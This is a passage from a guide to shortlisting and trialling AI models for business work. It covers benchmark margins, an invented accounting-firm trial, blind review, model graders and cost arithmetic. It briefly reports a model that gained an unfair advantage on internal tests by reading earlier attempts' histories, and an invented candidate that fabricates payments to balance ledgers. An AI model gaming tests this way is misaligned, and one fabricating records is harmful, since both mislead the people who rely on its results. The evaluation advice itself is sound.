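
Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) gives much the same advice for coding. It suggests that a model scoring 30% on SWE-bench probably isn't ready for production use, while one scoring 90% probably has the raw ability for complex work, and it warns against predicting better results from a 5-point gain. The article goes too far in saying that "the score carries no information" about work the benchmark didn't test, because the correlations show that it carries some.

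A firm can make two mistakes when it draws up a shortlist. If it keeps an unsuitable model, it pays for some extra testing and then finds out. If it drops a suitable one, it never tests that model and may not learn what it missed. Keeping a candidate is worthwhile when

chance that it is the best choice × gain from finding it > cost of testing it

Suppose testing one more model costs $600 in staff time, and the best model would save the firm $10,000 more than its second choice over the life of the contract. A candidate is then worth testing if it has more than a 6% chance of being the best. If the trial would identify the best model only half the time, the candidate needs more than a 12% chance. With r at 0.75 and only two models in contention, a model about 19 points behind the leader has a 6% chance of being the best, and one about 15 points behind has a 12% chance.

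A firm has reason to limit how many models it tests. If it can review 120 outputs in total, it can review 40 from each of three models but only 20 from each of six, which makes the models harder to tell apart.

### The procedure

The firm should start with its hard requirements for price, privacy, speed and availability, because no score makes up for failing one. It should measure price as the cost of a finished task at the effort setting it will use. A model fails on availability if the vendor offers it only to approved customers or if it refuses the firm's kind of request.

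Next, the firm picks two or three benchmarks close to the job, before looking at which models lead them. Close benchmarks tend to be somewhat better guides than general ones. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026), scores on tests written for particular occupations had an average rank correlation of 0.67 with GDPval scores for the same occupations, and they matched or beat general benchmarks in most comparisons. Even a test in the right field covers several skills, so its overall ranking can differ from the ranking on any one of them. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that in corporate finance, rankings on a single skill had a mean correlation of 0.84 with the overall ranking for commercial models and 0.70 for open ones.

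The benchmarks should also differ from one another. Lin and Lin point out that MMStar, a test of image understanding, takes 345 of its 1,500 questions from another test, MathVista. A buyer who relies on both counts some of the evidence twice.

The scores should come from one outside tester that ran every candidate in the same harness at a comparable effort setting. A candidate without such a score stays on the list for now.

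The firm then sets a margin by taking the smallest lead that chance would rarely produce on a test of that size and adding an allowance for differences in setup. An allowance of five points is reasonable when one tester used a decent standard harness, and ten is safer when the scores come from different vendors. The full sum is a generous margin, because chance and setup won't usually both work against the same model. Even a large test needs some margin. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) has 899 questions, which is still too few to distinguish models less than about 2 points apart.

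The firm drops a model only if it trails the leader by more than the margin on every benchmark the firm chose, because a single bad result may come from the harness rather than the model, as Qwen3.8-27B's did in Goose.

Finally, a good shortlist includes one cheap model, even if it falls somewhat below the line. In Siddiqui and Perera's call-centre simulation, GPT-6 Astra's plans were worth 6.8% of the cost of changing nothing, at $14.00 per run. Sol's were worth 6.5% at $2.47 per run, and a DeepSeek model's were worth 5.3% at $0.46. The most expensive model, a version of Claude Fable, came fourth.

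### An invented example

Suppose an accounting firm is choosing among six models to reconcile client ledgers (all figures here are invented). The firm picks a spreadsheet test and a bookkeeping test, each with 200 tasks, and finds scores for all six models from one outside tester. At these scores, a lead of up to about 9 points could be due to chance. The firm adds 5 points to allow for the effects of setup, which brings the margin to 14 points.

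| Model | Cost per ledger | Spreadsheet test | Bookkeeping test | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1.90 | 78% | 75% | Drop | Stores data abroad, which client contracts forbid |
| B | $1.60 | 74% | 70% | Keep | Above both cut-offs |
| C | $0.90 | 58% | 72% | Keep | Below the cut-off on only one test |
| D | $1.20 | 52% | 50% | Drop | Below both cut-offs |
| E | $0.12 | 57% | 55% | Keep | Slightly below both, but by far the cheapest |
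| F | $0.70 | 41% | 44% | Drop | Below both cut-offs |
| Cut-off | | 60% (74 − 14) | 58% (72 − 14) | | |

The firm removes A before setting the cut-offs so that it doesn't exclude usable models because of one it can't use. That leaves B, C and E to test on the firm's own ledgers.

A manager who went by the top score would buy A and might discover the problem with the contracts only after paying. With A ruled out, B scores highest on the spreadsheet test and C on the bookkeeping test, so the choice would depend on which table the manager read. The trial can show whether C's low spreadsheet score reflects a real weakness, which would matter a great deal for this job, or a fault in the tester's setup.

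Neither table would lead anyone to E, but E could still be the best buy. It costs $1.48 less per ledger than B and fails 17 more ledgers in every hundred, if the spreadsheet scores carry over. The two models therefore cost the same overall when a failed ledger costs

$1.48 / 0.17 ≈ $8.70

to put right. If a bookkeeper can find and fix a typical failure in five minutes, E probably wins. If failures take half an hour, or if some reach the client, B is worth the extra money.

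### When scores are enough, and when a shortlist isn't

Some choices don't justify a trial. Suppose an office wants a model to turn meeting notes into lists of actions. The people who attended the meeting will spot most mistakes, and the best model might save $100 a year more than the next best. A $600 trial to find it would be a waste. The office can choose any model that scores well, is cheap and can be cancelled monthly. Scores can also be enough for a more important choice if one candidate is at least 30 points ahead on several relevant tests and the others aren't cheaper, as long as people will check its work.

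Every model on a shortlist can also be inadequate, because comparing candidates with the leader doesn't show whether the leader can do the job. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tested 20 model configurations on 70 requests from professionals, each with the complete workbook or data file it referred to. Gemini 4 Argon came first, but it met every requirement in only 38.3% of attempts, and the median was 19.3%. A firm with similar work should include its current method on the shortlist and be willing to keep it.

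When no benchmark closely resembles the job, the firm has to rely on a general index, and the table's last column is the better guide. Even a model 20 points behind has about a one-in-five chance of being the better one, so the firm should widen the margin to keep more candidates.

When mistakes could do serious harm, a firm needs to know what kinds of errors a model makes as well as how often it makes them. Two models can both score 90% on a bookkeeping test even though one loses points for leaving columns unformatted and the other for inventing payments. Before using either model on a client's accounts, the firm should read a sample of the failed tasks, if the tester publishes them, or give both models a few tasks with known traps.

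## Testing the shortlist on your own work

The accounting firm has three models left, B, C and E, and an archive of supplier accounts that its bookkeepers have reconciled. It can give each model the files a bookkeeper had, then ask reviewers whether they would have accepted the result. The firm's figures are again invented.

Much of the official guidance for such trials is still in draft. Organisations that deploy AI are among the main intended readers of NIST's January 2026 draft on automated benchmark tests. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a NIST draft from August 2026, sets out a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own goals. The most practical advice comes from companies that test models for their own products.

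### Choosing the tasks

The firm should draw tasks at random from the past year's work. If it asks staff for good examples, it will mostly get the cases they remember, which tend to be unusual.

Microsoft suggests starting with five to ten everyday scenarios and leaving out edge cases. Anthropic suggests 20 to 50 tasks taken from real failures. Both are sensible ways to start improving a system, but they work less well for choosing between models. Ten tasks can reveal only a very large difference. Past failures are harder than normal work, and if they all came from the model the firm already uses, the test is biased against that model.

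A random sample may include too few rare tasks, since a kind that makes up 3% of the work will appear only about three times in 100. The firm therefore adds 20 rare or risky tasks, such as disputed invoices and payments in foreign currencies, to the 100 it draws at random from as many clients as possible. It reports those 20 separately so that they don't distort the acceptance rate.

Some of the 20 should contain a real problem and others should only look suspicious, so that a model can't do well by flagging everything. Anthropic had a similar difficulty when it tested web search in its chat product, and ended up including both questions that needed a search and questions that didn't. An accounting firm could get ideas from *Testing Gen AI platforms*, in which ICAEW, the accountancy body, gave three AI products an audit case about a company that sells jewellery. The facts included a £35 million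 dividend, high turnover among finance staff and a shareholder's wife working part-time as a "technical adviser".

The requests should stay as staff wrote them, even if they are untidy. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, builds its in-house test from its engineers' real sessions. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes one task, an error report pasted in with the single word "fix". Jain reports in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that these tasks separate models better than public benchmarks do.

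Past tasks may have been in the models' training data. This is unlikely for private ledgers, unless someone has pasted them into a service that trains on its customers' data. It is a bigger worry for work based on public documents. Ashurst's *Vox PopulAI* describes three trials at the global law firm between November 2023 and March 2024, which used only public data. In one part of the trials, AI tools summarised court cases, and the models may already have been trained on text about those cases. A firm testing models on this kind of work can use tasks it finished after the models came out, or check whether a model does much better on older tasks than on recent ones.

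The answer is more likely to leak through a finished reconciliation that someone has left in the task folder. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the history of earlier attempts. Each attempt should start from a clean copy of the files.

### Writing the standard first

Before anyone sees an output, the firm writes down what counts as acceptable, how many tasks it will run and what result would make it choose each model. Without a plan, it is easy to favour a model and then adjust the criteria to suit it, for example by deciding that formatting matters after seeing that the model formats well. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues recommend registering the plan in advance and documenting any later departure from it. They consider their protocol especially useful for small and medium-sized teams.

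Anthropic's rule is that a task is good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict on it. The accounting firm tests this by having two bookkeepers apply the draft standard to ten old reconciliations. They disagree on three because one rejects any file with typed-in totals, while the other fixes the totals without comment and accepts the file. The firm decides that totals must be formulas and also adds this requirement to the models' instructions, just as it would tell a new employee.

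The standard also has to separate serious errors from minor ones.

| Severity | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | A column is too narrow to read | Accept and note the fault |
| Major | The reconciliation misses a duplicate payment | Reject |
| Red line | The model invents a payment to make the account balance | Reject; a second confirmed case rules the model out |

The idea of a red line comes from *Real World, Blind Evals* (2025), which describes how Orbital, a company that makes software for property lawyers, tests new models. Its red lines are made-up clauses, made-up citations and confident guesses where a document doesn't give the answer. Orbital admits that even models that pass will sometimes fail with customers. That is why the accounting firm allows one case, though a firm with more at stake might allow none.

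### Running the candidates fairly

Each model should run in the harness the firm will use, with the same permissions, time limits and effort setting as in daily work. But that harness may favour one candidate. If the firm has spent months writing instructions for E, they will suit E better than C, and C may look worse than it is.

Orbital tests a new model first with its existing instructions and then with instructions adapted to that model. It says plenty of models go from "underwhelming" to "clear upgrade" once the instructions are adapted. The first test shows the firm what would happen if it switched today, and the second shows what it could get after some work.

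The tuning has to be fair as well. The firm spends the same number of hours tuning each candidate and uses tasks that won't appear in the final test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers tuning on the final test data one of the most common and serious mistakes. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final result. That split suits a tester trying to get the best results from one model, but a firm comparing similar models needs most of its tasks for the comparison. The Network also notes that the number of tuning tasks matters more than their share. The accounting firm uses 30 extra tasks for tuning and doesn't touch its main 100 until the instructions are final.

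During tuning, B twice invents a payment to make an account balance. The firm reads the records of both attempts and confirms that B had the correct invoices, so the harness didn't cause the errors. It drops B and avoids reviewing another 100 outputs.

Such records are worth reading even when a result looks good. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes an Anthropic engineer who was about to report a large gain for a newer model. The records showed that the model tended to limit how much data it requested from a database, which happened to avoid a fault in the harness. Much of the gain disappeared once the engineer fixed the fault.

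Low scores can be just as misleading. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, the test of reproducing scientific results. The grader had rejected answers such as 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991, and some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. Opus scored 95% after Anthropic fixed these problems and used a less restrictive harness. If every model fails a task in the firm's trial, the firm should check the task before judging the models.

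Repeating some tasks shows whether failures are predictable. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models, with each task repeated five times. Of two models with the same accuracy, one may fail the same tasks every time, so a firm can send that kind of work to a person, while the other may fail different tasks on each run, so the firm can't know what to hold back. The accounting firm repeats 20 tasks five times and has a script compare the closing balances, because having people review every repeat would cost too much.

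### Reviewing blind, with human work mixed in

For each of the 100 tasks, the firm now has C's file, E's file and the bookkeeper's original. It puts all three into the same template, removes names and other identifying details, and shuffles them. One reviewer judges all three versions of a task, so the reviewer's strictness affects them equally.

In Ashurst's blind study, each expert had a different case, which made it hard to tell whether a low score was due to a harsh expert or a difficult case. One expert noticed that an AI summary had the wrong verdict and gave it 1 out of 5 on every criterion. Others particularly disliked things such as inconsistent spelling or archaic vocabulary.

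Hiding the source also takes more than removing a name. Ashurst's experts recognised every summary a lawyer had written, though they failed to identify half of the AI ones. The firm found that signs of human authorship seemed to influence people's judgement of the work's quality. In a 2024 trial at ASIC, Australia's corporate regulator, the five assessors didn't know AI was involved, but three later said they had suspected it, according to iStart's *GenAI summarising may lead to more work*. The accounting firm therefore asks its reviewers to guess the source of each file after judging it. If they accept far more of the files they believe to be human work, the blinding hasn't worked and the baseline is too generous.

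Human work is still worth including, because an acceptance rate means little without a human rate to compare it with. Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance* reports that in the ASIC trial, summaries by ten staff members scored 81% and those by the AI model scored 47%. The model was Llama 2, which is now very old, so the 47% isn't relevant to choosing a model now. But the 81% shows that even experienced staff don't get full marks from their colleagues. Similarly, METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of the human programmers' changes they reviewed.

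The firm should use the bookkeepers' original, uncorrected drafts as its baseline. If it has kept only the corrected versions, a bookkeeper can redo 20 or 30 of the tasks. Someone else's baseline is a poor substitute. *Beyond the AI Hype*, by Hapke, Pu and colleagues, compared models with outsourced accountants, who may be better or worse than the firm's own staff. The researchers also work for Digits, which sells a competing accounting system.

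A second reviewer judges the files for 30 of the tasks, 90 in all, without seeing the first verdicts. The two reviewers agree on 82. They discuss the other eight, and if they disagreed because a rule was unclear, the firm clarifies the rule and applies it to every file, including those already judged.

Reviewers also record how long each file took and what was wrong with it, because their general impressions are less reliable. One Ashurst participant rated an AI tool's output 2 out of 5 for usability and saved no time with it, but would still have recommended it to a colleague. Time savings within the firm varied by task, from about 80% on UK corporate filings to 45% on first drafts of legal briefings.

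The kind of error a model makes affects how people should review its work. The team behind Ruby on Rails, a popular tool for building websites, published 792 runs from its own trial of coding models. Ruby on Rails (2026) reports that only a quarter of Claude Fable 5's failed attempts had changed the right files. When the GPT-5.6 models failed, they had usually found the right files but fixed them incorrectly. Each model failed only a handful of times, so the team calls this pattern a hint. If it holds, a reviewer of Fable's work should first check that it changed the right files.

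### When a model may do the grading

Anthropic recommends grading outputs with ordinary software checks wherever possible and with models only where those checks aren't enough. A script can confirm that a balance is correct or that every total is a formula. Judging whether an explanatory note is clear can be left to a model. People should make the final decision when the firm is choosing between candidate models. Model grading is most useful when there is too much work for people to read, such as when the firm is producing several thousand outputs a month after launch.

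The firm first has to check that the model's verdicts match those of its reviewers. Simple agreement is a poor measure. Reviewers in the trial accept about 77% of all files, so a model that accepted everything would agree with them 77% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The model that accepts everything gets a kappa of 0, and a perfect match gets 1. The two human reviewers agreed on 82 of 90 files, or 91%. By chance they would have agreed on about 65% of them (0.77² + 0.23²), so their kappa is about 0.75.

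Shopify's *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems* explains how the e-commerce company did this for Sidekick, its assistant for shop owners. At least three experts labelled real conversations. The AI judge's first kappa with the human labels was 0.02, hardly better than guessing. After Shopify repeatedly rewrote the judge's instructions, kappa rose to 0.61, compared with 0.69 between people. Shopify treats the human figure as the most it can expect from a judge. It also randomly replaces the judge with a person and trusts the judge only when the swap is hard to detect.

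Anthropic adds that a judge should assess one quality at a time and be allowed to answer "Unknown". Otherwise it may make up a verdict when it lacks the information.

Even a good judge can be too lenient, but a firm can correct for this. Suppose the judge accepts 84% of 1,000 outputs. People also review a random 100 of them and accept 78, while the judge accepts 85 of the same 100. The corrected acceptance rate is

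84 + (78 − 85) = 77%

This is a simple form of prediction-powered inference, which the International Network suggests for making AI grading more reliable. The firm should make the correction separately for each model, because a judge based on C might favour C. *Self-building benchmarks* (del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler, 2025) cites evidence that AI judges prefer text in their own style. People also have to repeat the check when a new model arrives, because a judge can be too lenient with it, as CAIS's judge was on the Remote Labor Index.

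### The results

The reviewers accept 84 of the bookkeepers' drafts, 78 of C's files and 70 of E's.

| | E accepted | E rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C accepted | 61 | 17 | 78 |
| C rejected | 9 | 13 | 22 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The models got different verdicts on 26 tasks, so the paired comparison gives a z of 8 / √26, or about 1.6. Two equally good models would produce a gap this large about 12% of the time, so the trial hasn't settled which is better. With 300 tasks and the same proportions, C would win 51 and E 27, giving a z of 24 / √78, or about 2.7. Equally good models would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. But the proportions may well change with more tasks, and C's lead could shrink.

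The firm may not need to settle the question, because it has to choose a model either way, and one wrong choice would cost more than the other. Each task is a single supplier's account, a little under half of a typical ledger. C costs $0.40 per task and E costs $0.05. Review takes eight minutes and costs $6. If the reviewer rejects the work, a bookkeeper spends an hour redoing it, which costs $45 including the check.

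cost per task = model charge + review + share rejected × rework

| | C | E |
|---|---|---|
| Model charge | $0.40 | $0.05 |
| Review | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| Rework | 0.22 × $45 = $9.90 | 0.30 × $45 = $13.50 |
| Total | $16.30 | $19.55 |

C costs eight times as much to run as E but saves $3.25 per task overall. Running C costs only $0.35 more per task, so it pays for itself if its true acceptance rate is even 0.8 points higher than E's. The recorded review time matters more, because the saving would disappear if C's files took four and a half minutes longer to check than E's.

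Both models also cost far less than doing the task by hand, which costs $45. On these figures, C would save money even if reviewers accepted only 15% of its drafts. Accounting Today's *AI can't do accounting* likewise argues that seniors and partners review accounting work anyway, so a model's draft only has to be a better starting point than the current one. But the savings calculation assumes that reviewers catch every mistake.

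### Is a larger trial worth the money?

Suppose the firm handles 2,000 of these tasks a year. Testing both models on another 200 would cost $2,490, nearly all of it for review. After the first 100 tasks, there is still about an 8% chance that E is the cheaper model, but if it is, the difference would probably be small. Compared with knowing for certain which model is cheaper, choosing C now costs the firm an average of just under 8 cents a task, or about $150 a year. The firm would need to handle more than 32,000 tasks a year for the extra testing to pay for itself within a year.

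So a small sample can be enough to make a decision even when it isn't enough to draw a statistical conclusion. But if C cost $3.50 more per task than E, its 8-point lead would almost exactly offset the extra cost, and testing more tasks would be much more useful.

The cost of the trial is a fair objection to running it. Reviewing the drafts from C, E and the bookkeepers costs $1,800 for the 100 main tasks. The 20 rare tasks add $360, the second reviewer $540 and the tuning tasks $540, for a total of $3,240 before setup time. C saves $6,500 a year compared with E, so the firm recovers the $3,240 in about six months. A firm with 200 such tasks a year would save only $650 and should run a much smaller trial, mainly to look for red-line errors.

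Having a model write the test could save money, but the test wouldn't include the firm's own files or its unwritten rules, which are the main reason for the trial. Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler had AI produce and grade practical exams for jobs in business, management and computing. When the exams used only text and no other tools, this was feasible for 149 of 2,058 tasks, or 7%.

### Errors that reviewers miss

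Suppose reviewers catch 90% of faulty files, and every file they reject really is faulty. They rejected 22 of C's files, so about 24 were faulty and 2.4 got through. For E, about 3.3 got through. If a missed error costs the firm $200 on average, the totals become:

| | C | E |
|---|---|---|
| Cost before missed errors | $16.30 | $19.55 |
| Missed errors | $4.89 | $6.67 |
| Total | $21.19 | $26.22 |

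C's advantage grows from $3.25 to about $5. But a stronger model's mistakes may be harder to spot because the rest of its work looks competent. If reviewers caught only 80% of C's faulty files, 5.5 faulty files in every hundred would get through, and C's total would rise to $27.30. E would then be cheaper, even though reviewers accept less of its work.

The firm would therefore learn more by checking the files it accepted more closely than by adding 200 tasks. This is easier with past work, because the firm already knows which payments turned out to be duplicates and which clients complained. It can also plant errors in some files and count how many the reviewers find, as long as it removes the errors before anyone uses the files.

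No affordable trial can show that a model never makes very serious errors. If it makes none in 100 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. At 2,000 tasks a year, that would be 60 serious errors. The 20 risky tasks help, but the firm also has to rely on review and on monitoring the model in use.

### A limited live trial

Tests on past tasks leave out part of the job. In daily work, an invoice may be missing, a client may answer a question late, and a reviewer can send a draft back for changes. Reviewers also know which drafts come from the model, and after a month of good ones they may stop reading carefully.

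The firm starts with one team and one kind of task. C prepares a random half of the team's supplier accounts and bookkeepers prepare the rest, so the firm can compare the total time to a finished account. People check every file. Orbital similarly changes one part of its system at a time and keeps a way to switch back.

A live trial should have an end date, or it may become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. The Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025) covers 14 weeks and 218 staff, far more people than the accounting firm needs. But the firm may need as many weeks, because it has only about 40 of these tasks a week and C will prepare only 20 of them.

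The firm also decides in advance when it would stop and who has the authority to do so:

| Condition | Reason |
|---|---|
| An invented payment reaches a client | The harm is serious, and review has failed |
| Reviewers accept fewer than 33 of the first 50 files | This would happen only about 2% of the time if the true rate were still 78% |
| Reviewers find fewer than 14 of 20 planted errors | Review isn't catching enough for the cost calculation to hold |
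| The average review takes more than 15 minutes | The saving is much smaller than the trial on past tasks suggested |

The firm can stop without giving up on C. For example, it might find that the accounting software changed its export format, fix the import and start again.

After a good live trial, the firm may want to drop review for routine accounts. The Princeton researchers warn that 90% accuracy may be fine when a person checks the work but inadequate when nobody does. In this example, dropping review would save $6 per file, but about 24 of every 100 files would go out with a fault. At $200 each, the faults would cost about $49 per file.

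### When to test again

A trial result applies to one model in one harness on one kind of work, and any of these can change. *How we built Parloa's model evaluation system* (Luque Pérez and Deutsch, 2026) describes how, in a single week, one provider might withdraw a model, another might change its prices and a new model might top a leaderboard. Parloa, which makes AI agents for customer service, used to need weeks to set up each model comparison. The video-editing company Descript can now replay real projects and measure quality, cost, speed and errors in under six hours, according to *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026).

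A small firm can manage with much less. It can keep 30 tasks that C passed every time and that a script can check, and rerun them after every update to the model or harness. If C normally passes each task 98% of the time, three or more failures would happen by chance in only about 2% of reruns, so they are a good reason to investigate. These reruns catch sudden drops in performance but not gradual decline, so people should also keep reviewing a random sample of current work.

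A full new trial makes sense when a new model looks much better or cheaper, or when the work changes, for example when the firm takes on clients who trade in several currencies. The trial needs fresh tasks, because by then the firm will have adjusted its instructions to fix C's failures on the old ones, which would give C an unfair advantage over a new model.

Most price changes don't call for a new trial, because the firm can redo the cost calculation. If missed errors are ignored, C's charge would have to rise from $0.40 to $3.65 per task before E became cheaper overall. At its current charge, C would still cost less overall even if E were free.
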